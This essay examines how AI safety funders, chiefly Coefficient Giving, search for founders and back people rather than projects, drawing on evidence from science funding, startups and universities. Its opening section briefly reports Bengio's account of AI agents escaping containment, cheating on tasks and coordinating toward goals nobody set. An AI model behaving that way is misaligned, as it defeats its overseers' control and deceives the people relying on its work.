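### The call to leave the frontier companies

In September 2026, Bengio wrote about recent incidents in which AI agents had escaped their containment, cheated on tasks and coordinated toward goals that nobody had set (*Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*). On October 8, in his article for Transformer, he urged employees who put safety first to leave the companies building the most advanced AI. He addressed the article to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work", and admitted that he had once believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved.

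Few other people could make this appeal with as much authority. It may well help LawZero recruit, since the laboratory is hiring and some of those who leave will want to keep working on safety. Bengio therefore has an interest in people following his advice, though he began warning about the companies' methods before LawZero was founded.

The appeal could also make LawZero's work harder to put into practice. Serban calls Scientist AI "the ideal solution" for monitoring the most advanced AI systems, but a guardrail can block a company's agents only if the company installs it, and Bengio is asking the employees most likely to argue for installing it to leave. Bengio has better access to ministers than almost any other scientist, and governments could require companies to use independent guardrails, but governments would first need evidence that one works.

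## Naming the gap first and then recruiting a founder

Yoshua Bengio had published his plan for a safer kind of AI before LawZero opened, and Stuart Russell's theory was two years old when Open Philanthropy funded his center. Coefficient Giving's staff now often work in the opposite order, deciding that an organization is missing and outlining what it should do before they look for someone to run it.

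Luke Muehlhauser investigated the Georgetown grant in 2019 and now leads the funder's AI governance and policy team. He described this kind of founder search in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. His team identifies a critical gap, recruits a strong founder for a project to fill it, and helps the founder start quickly. He calls this active grantmaking, as opposed to waiting for applications and renewals. The funder chooses the problem much as it would in project-based giving and the leader as it would in people-based giving.

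Muehlhauser argued that powerful AI might arrive soon and that many critical gaps had attracted no good applications. Money was available, since he expected Good Ventures to supply about $1 billion for AI grants in 2026, and dozens of other donors were also taking Coefficient Giving's advice. In September, the funder's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reported AI safety commitments of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone. A funder growing this fast can run short of good proposals, but searching for a founder takes far more staff time per dollar than making an ordinary grant. To free some staff time, Muehlhauser's team closed one of its requests for proposals.

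### From a gap to a grant

The funder's program staff study a subject such as information security, decide what nobody is doing well, and outline a project to fill the gap. Muehlhauser listed examples in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (2025). He wanted technology for checking whether countries comply with AI treaties, a better system for reporting AI incidents, and policy advice in countries that AI safety groups had neglected. By May he had added a credible scorecard of AI companies and more specialized outside auditors.

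Coefficient Giving's job advertisement *Recruiter* (2025) gives the fullest account of how the funder looks for founders. The recruiter contacts possible founders directly, collects referrals from grantees and other organizations, and manages outside search firms when a role is very specialized. The funder expected that many strong candidates had only recently taken an interest in AI risk and were not yet in its networks.

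Muehlhauser later wrote that much of the method's success came from finding people outside his team's immediate networks who then built large new organizations. If so, founder search partly addresses the old worry that funders back their friends. But he gave no names or numbers, and candidates recommended by grantees still come through the funder's wider network.

Candidates first have a screening call, in which the recruiter assesses their interest, suitability and agreement with the strategy. They then go through interviews and work tests designed for founders. Holden Karnofsky had distrusted interviews and thought that working with someone for a long time was the only good way to judge them. A funder recruiting for its own project can give candidates a work test, which would have been hard for Open Philanthropy to do with Russell, but it can learn little from a short exercise about how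 someone will manage 20 employees. The funder may get a longer look at some future founders through MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, members of the funder's staff mentor fellows there, and founding organizations is one of their listed subjects.

In September 2026 the funder added a public call for founders, Project Tailwind. Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* also describes talent scouts, a bounty for successful referrals, and pitch days with partner organizations. Promising applicants submit a proposal covering their record and their plans, then have a short pitch meeting. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out three sizes of grant:

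| Stage | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | 9 to 18 months | Develop the idea, build a team and test the approach |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | 18 to 36 months | Launch and expand the organization |
| Scale | $20 million to $200 million or more | Not fixed | Back an outstanding founding team or expand a proven organization |

Founders also get advice. A grantmaker who commented on Muehlhauser's post as "cb" said that staff discuss strategy with new projects, help them make key hires and introduce them to useful people. One colleague had worked closely with Heron AI Security, a group that builds the field of AI security, on a shortlist of urgent problems.

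The funder has set no date for stepping back. *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, a 2026 Coefficient Giving job description, lists one team's duties as ranging from writing proposals for new organizations to supporting them "once they exist". A founder whose work is going well can apply for the next grant within three months. The funder's influence probably lasts until the organization finds other donors, which may take a while because, as Muehlhauser acknowledged, money from other funders is scarcer.

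### How much freedom a recruited founder has

Muehlhauser wrote in 2025 that his team reshapes each project around the founder's "strengths and strategic perspectives". But the recruiter screens candidates for agreement with the project's vision. Both can be true if founders can choose their methods and staff but must accept the funder's account of the problem.

Project Tailwind is less prescriptive. It lists suggested initiatives, but the funder invites founders to pitch something better and expects the best of them to have strong opinions. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* advertises the program as offering "substantial founder autonomy", though an advertisement is weaker evidence than grant terms would be.

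A funder who searches for a founder claims to know better than the founder what is missing, and relies on the founder to know better how to build it. This division of labor makes sense for an incident-reporting system, because people broadly know what such a system should do. It would have suited Russell's center less well, because part of his job was to work out what AI safety research should study.

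A founder may also discover, six months in, that the funder misunderstood the gap. Saying so is risky when the first grant lasts at most 18 months and the people who wrote the outline may help decide on the next one. A recruit who has left another career for the project has much less protection than Russell, who had tenure and five years of funding. The funder's willingness to hear bad news therefore matters more than any promise of autonomy.

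The method also has the funder do some of the work that directors used to do. Coefficient Giving's *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*, a job description from the summer of 2026, asks the funder's own grantmakers for "policy entrepreneurship", meaning identifying the organizations and ideas that need to exist and finding or developing founders to build them. Jason Matheny did much of this himself at Georgetown, regardless of who first proposed the center. If one team in Washington specifies several new groups, it can make sure they don't duplicate each other, but the groups will also share any mistake the team makes about what Washington needs.

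### Organizations that began with a gap

Muehlhauser called founder search a success in both of his posts but did not name any organization it had produced. Outsiders therefore can't count the searches, let alone compare the successes with the failures.

The most prominent new organizations of 2026 may not have started with a funder naming a gap. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, an alignment research organization under Geoffrey Irving. The grant is its largest ever for AI safety and almost three times what it gave to launch the Georgetown center. It also approved an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved that grant 12 days after the first conversation. Coefficient Giving says that it helps create organizations it thinks should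 exist, but it doesn't say who proposed either of these. Tsimerman's grant looks at least as much like the older practice of backing an eminent academic as like recruiting a founder to fill a gap.

A better-documented case comes from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a nonprofit that supports the effective altruism movement. In 2024 it was developing a project to give AI safety groups non-financial support. According to *CEA seeks co-founder for AI safety group support spin-off*, CEA had hired one co-founder, Agustín Covarrubias, who spent a couple of months helping to plan the project. It then advertised for a second and intended to make the project independent within four months. CEA would pay the new co-founder until late July, but pay after that depended on the project finding a funder. Someone recruited through one of Coefficient Giving's searches faces less of this risk, because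 Coefficient Giving can fund the project itself. Covarrubias's role in the planning probably made it easier for him to take over someone else's idea.

MATS, one of Coefficient Giving's best-known successes, began as a student side project rather than as a response to a gap that a funder had named. Some students connected with a Stanford group on existential risk thought there should be a summer program to prepare people for careers in AI safety. Coefficient Giving first gave MATS $250,000 in 2019, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2025). MATS had five fellows in its first cohort and no permanent full-time staff. It now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 people, and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

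Other funders put more weight on such surprises. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* predicts that a meaningful share of the new fund's best grants will be for things its managers "wouldn't have known to solicit". Among the projects presented by Catalyze Impact, an incubator for AI safety organizations, Anchor Research tests whether AI systems stay safe when they run for days or weeks, which a funder might well have put on a list of gaps. Another, Aintelope, hopes to align advanced AI through cooperation mechanisms inspired by biology, an idea that a program officer would be very unlikely to specify. Most unusual ideas fail, but a funder that closes its open calls to make time for searches will see fewer unusual ideas of any quality. Project Tailwind has restored some of this openness by accepting founders' own ideas.

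### Longview and AIM

Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors and makes its own AI grants, also starts with gaps. Longview's *US AI Policy Grantmaker* (2026) lists three ways its staff might fill one: recruit a founder, encourage an existing organization to start a new team, or publish a request for proposals. Longview therefore doesn't have to create an organization whenever it finds a gap. An established think tank may already have the payroll, reputation and contacts that a new founder would spend a year acquiring. Coefficient Giving similarly tells Tailwind applicants to talk to people already working on the problem, and offers to consider a new team inside an existing group.

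Ambitious Impact (AIM), whose incubator has mostly started charities in global health and animal welfare, separates the idea from the founder more completely by having its researchers choose the ideas. According to *Want to start a philanthropic organization*, participants train for two months, receive a researched idea unless they bring their own, and get a matched co-founder and up to $200,000. That maximum equals the smallest Tailwind grant. AIM can therefore try many founders cheaply, while Coefficient Giving has to be much surer of each one, at least for its larger grants.

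AIM's experience also gives some idea of how long recruited founders stay. *Spiro*, a charity that came out of the program, reports in an update that one of the two founders left around the two-year mark in a number of AIM's organizations. The departure often seemed to benefit the organization, which by then depended less on having both founders. This is one charity's impression, but it suggests that a second founder can be an inexpensive way to reduce key-person risk. A Tailwind seed grant lasts 18 to 36 months, so such a departure may well happen during the grant.

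### The argument under the post

Muehlhauser's post drew sharp replies, partly because it was an appeal for job applicants. The blogger Scott Alexander asked why granting millions of dollars had to wait for more staff when he could immediately name five existing groups, including MATS and the AI testing organization METR, that could each use another $10 million. He sometimes helps choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires people for a month or two to investigate applicants and then gives away millions.

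Muehlhauser answered that a good group can have unmet needs for several reasons. It may want a wider mix of donors, or its extra spending may fall below Coefficient Giving's standard. It may have received a grant too recently for staff to review it again, or it may still be waiting in the queue. With the last two reasons, Muehlhauser partly concedes the point, because they mean that time spent on founder searches delays money for groups that are ready to use it. Another commenter, Julia Wise, pointed out that Coefficient Giving had already supported almost all of Alexander's five examples.

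Whether the delay is worth it depends on how much more good a new organization does per dollar. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $10 million renewal takes 50 hours of staff time, while a search takes 500 hours and leads to a $5 million grant. The renewal moves $200,000 per hour and the search $10,000, so each dollar from the search has to do 20 times as much good. But a strong grantee would probably get the money eventually. If only a fifth of the renewal's value depends on making it now, the required ratio falls to

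(200,000 × 0.2) / 10,000 = 4.

If half of the new organizations fail completely, the others have to do eight times as much good per dollar as the renewal. That's possible when nobody else will fill the gap, but demanding. Coefficient Giving has also continued to support existing groups. By September its staff had recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

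Marcus Abramovitch, another commenter, doubted that the field needed more grantmakers. He estimated that it had about 1,400 full-time workers and 50 full-time grantmakers, or 28 workers for each grantmaker. At roughly ten people per organization, each grantmaker would have about three organizations to cover. The grantmaker cb thought 1,400 was too low and the ratio uninformative, because founder searches bring in people the count leaves out. Abramovitch accepted that such work takes longer, but replied that a surplus of money might equally be a reason for grantmakers to do the work themselves.

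The shortage of grantmakers is also partly the funder's choice. More than 1,500 people applied for the advertised jobs, according to a rejection email that one commenter posted. Muehlhauser said his team often hires fewer people than it planned because it won't lower its standard and its managers have little time to spare.

Buhl, a commenter who had done some incubator work, objected that it is hard to convey a vision to someone else, and that people with the talent to found an organization are often already doing something equally good. Buhl thought that founding one thing yourself is usually more effective than getting others to found a couple. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker on Muehlhauser's team, replied to a related question about lowering the standard of investigation. He said funders were already investigating less rigorously than a year earlier, but acknowledged that this didn't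 fully answer Buhl.

Some of Coefficient Giving's existing practices partly address these problems. It reshapes projects around their founders, so less of the original vision has to survive the handover. It also recruits from outside AI safety, and a successful manager from another industry isn't leaving an important safety job. But it wants founders from the leading AI companies too, where it believes many employees could do more good by starting their own projects. That is harder to judge when the employee already works on safety.

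An older post, *There should be more AI safety orgs*, argues that the field needs new organizations because existing ones don't grow fast enough to absorb the available talent. Its author had just founded a new organization and admitted to being biased. The post also grants that in most normal circumstances people would do better to join an existing organization and learn from its staff.

In July, Aaron Scher said he expected active grantmaking to be very hard and asked for a record of results that would show otherwise. He thought that the field had plenty of money and few strong applicants, and that the value of extra grantmakers therefore depended on whether active grantmaking works. Nobody from Coefficient Giving replied. Another commenter, Jay K, agreed with much of what Scher said but suggested some possible successes, including several research organizations started by the nonprofit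 Convergent Research. To judge the method, outsiders would also need to know how many searches ended without a founder and how many of the new organizations closed or changed their purpose.

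## Evidence from science, startups and universities on backing people

There are too few AI safety centers to compare statistically, but researchers have studied larger numbers of similar bets on biologists, startups and universities. Citations, sales and official ratings give some measure of success in those fields. A funder can learn only so much from them, because an AI safety center sells nothing at a market price, has few close peers, and may take a decade to show results.

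### Freedom for elite biologists

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and urged him to drop the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He took the money, put almost all his effort into the third project, and in 2007 shared a Nobel Prize for it. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2009), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso asked whether scientists make more breakthroughs when a funder openly gives them freedom to choose their projects.

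The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder, says it backs "people, not projects". It usually appoints an investigator for five years and renews the appointment at least once. Investigators can change direction at any time, the first review is lenient, and anyone HHMI drops gets two more years of funding to wind down their work. A typical grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) lasted three years and paid for a specified project.

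A fair comparison needs scientists about as good as HHMI's who were not appointed. The researchers had no list of runners-up, so they compared the 73 investigators appointed from 1993 to 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields. They estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from earlier publications, NIH funding and personal details. They dropped four investigators too outstanding to match and 45 prize winners who had almost no chance, then gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled HHMI's choices. A prize winner with a 50% chance of appointment counted four times as much as one with a 20% chance. They then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

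In the preferred estimate, an appointment increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39%. It increased the number among the most-cited 5% of papers by 55%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 97%.

Azoulay and colleagues also counted "hits", papers that ranked higher than anything the scientist had published before, and "flops", papers that ranked lower than the scientist's previous worst. HHMI investigators had 35% to 43% more hits and 31% to 37% more flops, depending on the weighting. The researchers took the extra flops as a sign of riskier work, since a program that only picked rising stars should not produce more flops.

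I would expect about that many extra flops, though, from people who publish 39% more papers of the same average riskiness.

The raw averages were also almost identical, at about 3.5 flops per scientist in each group, so the difference appears only after statistical adjustment. The topics the investigators studied are better evidence of exploration. The keywords in their papers overlapped with their own earlier work about 10% less than the prize winners' did, and a wider range of journals cited their papers.

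Selection probably still explains some of the difference. HHMI's investigators were already publishing more just before their appointments, and the judges may have noticed promise that publication counts don't capture. The program also combined freedom with long funding, expert feedback and generous budgets, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. HHMI's investigators did not publish more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. The science blog Nintil calls the effect so large that it is "perhaps too good to be true", and doubts that the approach would work beyond a narrow elite, a doubt Azoulay and colleagues share.

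Funders of centers have the opposite problem with scale, because they make too few grants to count on a success. If each grant has a 10% chance of a great success, a funder with 73 grants can expect about seven, while a funder with five centers has a 59% chance of getting none. The evidence on timing applies better to centers. HHMI's investigators pulled ahead only four or five years after their appointments, so even in biology, where papers appear quickly, a two-year review would have missed the benefit. Coefficient Giving's smallest grants to new founders run out even sooner, after 9 to 18 months.

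HHMI was also stricter than its reputation for freedom suggests. It ended about 16% of appointments after the first term and 28% of the remaining ones after the second. Past achievement counted for much more in the second review. The reviewers were eminent scientists from outside the program. An AI safety funder would find it harder to assemble such a panel because many people qualified to judge a center already depend on that funder.

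### Smaller effects and less famous scientists

NIH has tried something similar with an award that supports an investigator's whole research program. Daniel Lew, a biologist at Duke University, told the Good Science Project that the freedom and longer timeframe made up for an expected 12% cut in his funding. Unpublished NIH figures from 2022 showed that recipients had "slightly higher productivity and citations" than comparable scientists on project grants. This is a much weaker result than HHMI's, and scientists who want such an award may differ from those who don't.

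Funders who back people can also end up backing famous people. *Patterns of Research Funding Across Research Subjects* (2026), a study of Canadian grants, reviews evidence that concentrating money on an elite brings diminishing returns. It cites an analysis by Wahls in which less prestigious American institutions produced 65% more publications per dollar, with 35% higher citation impact. A science agency can respond by making more, smaller grants. A funder that wants one center has to choose one director, but it could instead start several small centers under less famous people.

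*The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) summarizes evidence that the effect of funding on research depends on career stage. Veugelers and colleagues found that European Research Council grants made early-career scientists more likely to do risky research than unsuccessful applicants, but they found no such effect for senior scientists. The council's selection process also penalized risky work. In Japan, Wang and colleagues found that competitive project grants produced more novel research on average than block funding did, but this held only for high-status scientists, and the relationship was negative for low-status ones. Freedom may therefore change a junior researcher's work more than that of an eminent professor, who could already do much as they liked.

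Funders would have less reason to bet on people if reviewers could reliably identify the best plans. *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026) examined education research funded by the US National Science Foundation. A proposal's novelty made no systematic difference to how much the grant increased a scholar's publications or the standing of the journals that published them. This is a reason not to choose a plan for its novelty, but it doesn't settle whether reviewers can identify the best plans, because a plan can be good without being novel.

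The result also depends on what researchers count. *Comparing the outputs of intramural and extramural grants* examined 1,594 grants to NIH's own scientists and 97,054 grants to outsiders. The outside grants produced more papers and citations per dollar, while the in-house grants were more cost-effective at producing research that influenced later clinical work. This suggests that judging a policy center by its publications could be misleading, although the comparison doesn't separate the effect of backing people from that of backing projects.

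### The jockey and the horse

Karnofsky compared philanthropy to venture capital, where investors disagree about whether to bet on the managers, whom they call the jockey, or the business, which they call the horse. Arthur Rock, an early investor in Apple, bet on jockeys because he believed a great team could find a good opportunity even far from its current market. Don Valentine, who bet on horses, invested in Cisco because he saw a huge market, although many others had turned it down because they thought its team was weak.

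Kaplan, Sensoy and Strömberg (2009), in *Should Investors Bet on the Jockey or the Horse?*, followed 50 venture-backed companies from an early business plan to their first public sale of shares and then to an annual report about three years later. At the time of the plan, the median company was almost two years old, with 22 employees and no revenue.

Only one company changed its core business, but managers changed much more often. The chief executive from the time of the business plan was still in charge at 72% of the companies when they went public, and at only 44% by the later annual report. The pattern was similar among all the non-financial startups that went public in 2004, of which 7.5% had changed their line of business. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that investors should give somewhat more weight to the business, because a company can replace a poor manager more easily than a poor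 idea.

However, the study defined a line of business broadly. Of the 50 companies, 31 broadened or narrowed what they did without counting as having changed their line of business. By this standard, the Georgetown center stayed in the same business when it added biotechnology. The result therefore supports choosing a problem carefully, but not holding a director to a detailed plan.

A more serious weakness is that every company in the study succeeded well enough to go public. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 8% of startups with strong founders go public and 2% of those with weak founders do, and that boards replace half the founders in each group before then. Half of the public companies will have new leaders, even though a strong founder made success four times as likely. High turnover among successful companies therefore can't show that the first leader's quality was unimportant.

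Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge the gap but doubt that including failed companies would change their conclusion. They cite research by Beckman and Burton in which the backgrounds of founding teams did not predict whether a company went public. They also cite Bhide's study of 100 fast-growing companies, many of which adjusted or changed their first idea. Bhide looked at an earlier stage, before a business had settled down, which is also the stage at which a funder chooses a founding director.

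A center's director is also harder to replace than a startup's chief executive. Venture capitalists often have enough control to dismiss a chief executive, and they can see from weak sales when to consider it. A philanthropist who gives money to a university can't dismiss the director and may not know for years that the work is poor. The first choice of leader therefore matters more for a center than for a startup with an active board.

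### What early investors respond to

Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws (2014), in *Attracting Early Stage Investors*, ran an experiment on AngelList, a website where startups look for investors. The site regularly emailed investors about promising companies. Each email described the business and could also include information about the founding team, the company's progress with customers, and its current investors. AngelList included each kind of information only if it was impressive enough, for example if the founders had attended Stanford or worked at Google.

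In the summer of 2013, the researchers randomly hid some of this information. They sent 16,981 emails about 21 startups to 4,494 investors, so that different investors saw different information about the same startup. Investors clicked to learn more in 16.5% of the emails they opened. Showing the team information raised the click rate by 2.2 percentage points. Information about customers raised it by 1.6 points and information about current investors by 1.0, but neither increase was statistically significant.

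The difference between 2.2 and 1.6 points is small, and the fact that only one of the results is significant doesn't prove that investors cared more about teams than customers. It is more persuasive that experienced investors responded only to the team, while people who had never invested responded to all three. Investors who specialized in a startup's industry responded to the team as strongly as everyone else did. They could judge the idea for themselves, so they probably valued the founders' ability to carry it out.

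In the published version of the paper, Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws (2017) describe investing based on the team as a rational strategy. But their experiment measured investors' interest, not returns. Bernstein told Zimmerman (2015), in *Shai Bernstein*, that an investor might cut 1,000 business plans to 50 meetings and then to two investments, and that he and his colleagues had studied the first cut. Investors can shorten a list quickly by favoring graduates of famous universities, whether or not those graduates build better companies. Experienced investors may have done well for other reasons, such as access to the best deals, and may have learned the same rule of thumb from each other.

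An investor's belief in a startup can also help it succeed. *Do Startups Benefit from Their Investors' Reputation?*, by Bernstein, Mehta and colleagues, describes another AngelList experiment, which randomly varied whether job seekers were shown that a top investor had funded a startup. The same company attracted significantly more interest when they were, especially if it was at an early stage. A well-known philanthropist's grant may likewise help a new center recruit. If the center then does well, its success is partly a result of the funder's choice, so it is only partial evidence that the funder chose well.

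### When a founder dies

Founders often leave because their company is doing badly, or because it is doing so well that they have better offers. Comparing companies that kept their founders with companies that lost them would therefore be misleading. Sascha Becker and Hans Hvide avoided much of this problem by studying companies whose founders had died.

*Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (2022) reports that an entrepreneur's death does large and lasting damage to a startup. Small startups became less likely to survive, and sales at larger ones fell by about 60% on average. The study used tax records of 73,000 Norwegian companies founded between 1999 and 2015, according to Monash Business School's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?* It counted anyone who owned at least 10% of a company at the start as an entrepreneur, and about 1,500 of these people died.

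*Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (Becker and Hvide, 2015), an earlier version of the study with 205 deaths, explains the method. Becker and Hvide matched each company whose majority owner died with a similar one founded in the same year whose owner lived, and compared the two before and after the death. The companies that lost their owners showed no sign of recovery four or five years later. The damage was greater in industries with highly educated founders and more research spending, where the companies are most like a research center.

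A sudden change of leader might hurt any young company, so Becker and Hvide also looked at chief executives who had not founded the company. Their deaths did much less harm, which suggests that founders contribute something a hired manager does not. In Brazil, Medeiros Junior (2016) found that losing a founder cut a startup's credit by 63%, mainly when the founder was also a manager. (Open Philanthropy, by contrast, increased its funding five months after Jason Matheny left Georgetown.)

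These results seem to conflict with those of Kaplan and colleagues, who studied companies that replaced many founders and still succeeded. This is partly because a board can choose when to replace a founder and can find a successor first. Size may also matter. In the earlier Norwegian study, companies with five to eight employees suffered badly, but the largest fifth showed no clear effect, perhaps because those companies varied so much. The median company in the American study would have been among the largest in the Norwegian one. The earlier Norwegian study also found weaker effects in companies more than seven years old, though the final study still found a serious setback after eight years.

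A founding director's departure is usually less damaging than a death, because the director can train a successor, introduce them to donors and answer questions afterward, as Allan Dafoe did for GovAI. A nonprofit also has no shares to pass to heirs. The 60% fall in sales is therefore better treated as a bad case than as a forecast. But a center has no sales figures, so its funder might notice the damage later than an investor would.

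Early employees, like founders, can be hard for a young organization to replace. NBER's *Assessing the Importance of Key Personnel at Startup Firms* (2021) summarizes a study by Choi, Goldschlag, Haltiwanger and Kim, who examined the premature deaths of founders and of other employees who joined in a startup's first year. They attributed a new company's prospects to expertise and customer relationships held across this whole group. A funder that watches only the director could miss the loss of the person who manages the data or knows the officials.

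### Scholars in charge of universities

Goodall (2009), in *Highly Cited Leaders and the Performance of Research Universities*, asked whether a university's research improves after it appoints a distinguished scholar as its head. She counted how often other researchers had cited the work of each of 157 heads of 55 British universities. She adjusted the counts for discipline, since a leading molecular biologist may have ten times as many citations as a leading social scientist. She then compared these scores with how many departments received top grades in national research assessments in 1992, 1996 and 2001.

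The heads of the ten universities that improved most between 1992 and 2001 had an average score of 9.6 in the early and mid-1990s, compared with 3.1 at the ten that improved least. Across all the universities, those whose heads scored ten points higher gained about 2.4 more top-rated departments over the nine years. The university's income and the head's age and discipline did not explain the difference.

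But although heads' scores in 1992 predicted improvement by 1996, scores in 1996 did not significantly predict improvement by 2001. Goodall suggests that leaders need longer to change a university, but this doesn't explain why the shorter period from 1992 to 1996 showed an effect. She also could not test whether the same university did better when a more cited head replaced a less cited one. A university that has already decided to improve its research might appoint a scholar as part of the plan, and the improvement could come from the plan rather than the scholar.

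Goodall interviewed 26 university heads in Britain and the United States about possible causes. They told her that a head who is a scholar has more credibility with academics, understands their work, sets a higher standard, and signals to recruits and donors that research matters. These explanations are plausible, but university heads have an interest in believing that their role makes a difference.

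The explanation about credibility fits Stuart Russell's center well, since it depends on attracting good doctoral students and respected colleagues. But a British university already has hundreds of scholars and regular outside assessments, while a new center has neither. Goodall argues more broadly that the leader of an expert organization should be expert in its main work. For a center that advises governments, this would mean experience of how officials make decisions more than citations, but her data cover only research. A distinguished scholar can also neglect relationships that an organization needs to survive, as happened at Nick Bostrom's institute.

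### Choosing a director, a problem and a successor

The research gives funders some reason to choose a director who has done the center's main work well, and less reason to give weight to a famous employer or university. It also suggests that freedom works best when people have it for a long time. A funder could copy HHMI by promising five years of support, an easy first review, a demanding second one, and money to wind down if the grant isn't renewed. The promise of that money might also persuade a good candidate to leave a secure job. If several people look promising but none has an outstanding record, the funder may learn more from a few small grants to less established researchers than from one large grant.

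The startup evidence supports choosing the problem as carefully as the person. Successful companies rarely left their original market, so a funder shouldn't assume that a brilliant director will make up for a badly chosen subject. The funder can choose a broad subject, such as the security risks of AI, and let the director choose the projects, unless the director's job includes working out what the field should study, as Russell's did.

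Funders should also treat a founder's departure as normal. In the study by Kaplan and colleagues, 44% of chief executives remained after about six years, or roughly 13% leaving each year. At that rate, if directors leave only at the end of a year, on average someone else would run the center for 23% of a five-year grant.

Suppose losing the founder would cut the center's value by 60%, as it cut the Norwegian companies' sales, and a capable deputy would halve the loss. The deputy would then save about 7% of the grant's expected value, which over five years is nearly $700,000 for a $10 million center and almost $3.8 million for a $55 million center. The smaller sum might not cover a senior salary, and the 60% figure is probably too high for a planned departure. A small center would therefore need a deputy whose daily work justifies the hire, while a large one can afford to hire someone partly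 as a successor.

Kaplan and colleagues also found that companies replaced more of their managers when they had more assets that could outlast their staff, such as patents and equipment. For a center, the equivalent assets are datasets, software, written methods and contracts with donors. The funder can pay for these from the first year, and can ask the director to share important contacts with colleagues before anyone has a reason to leave.
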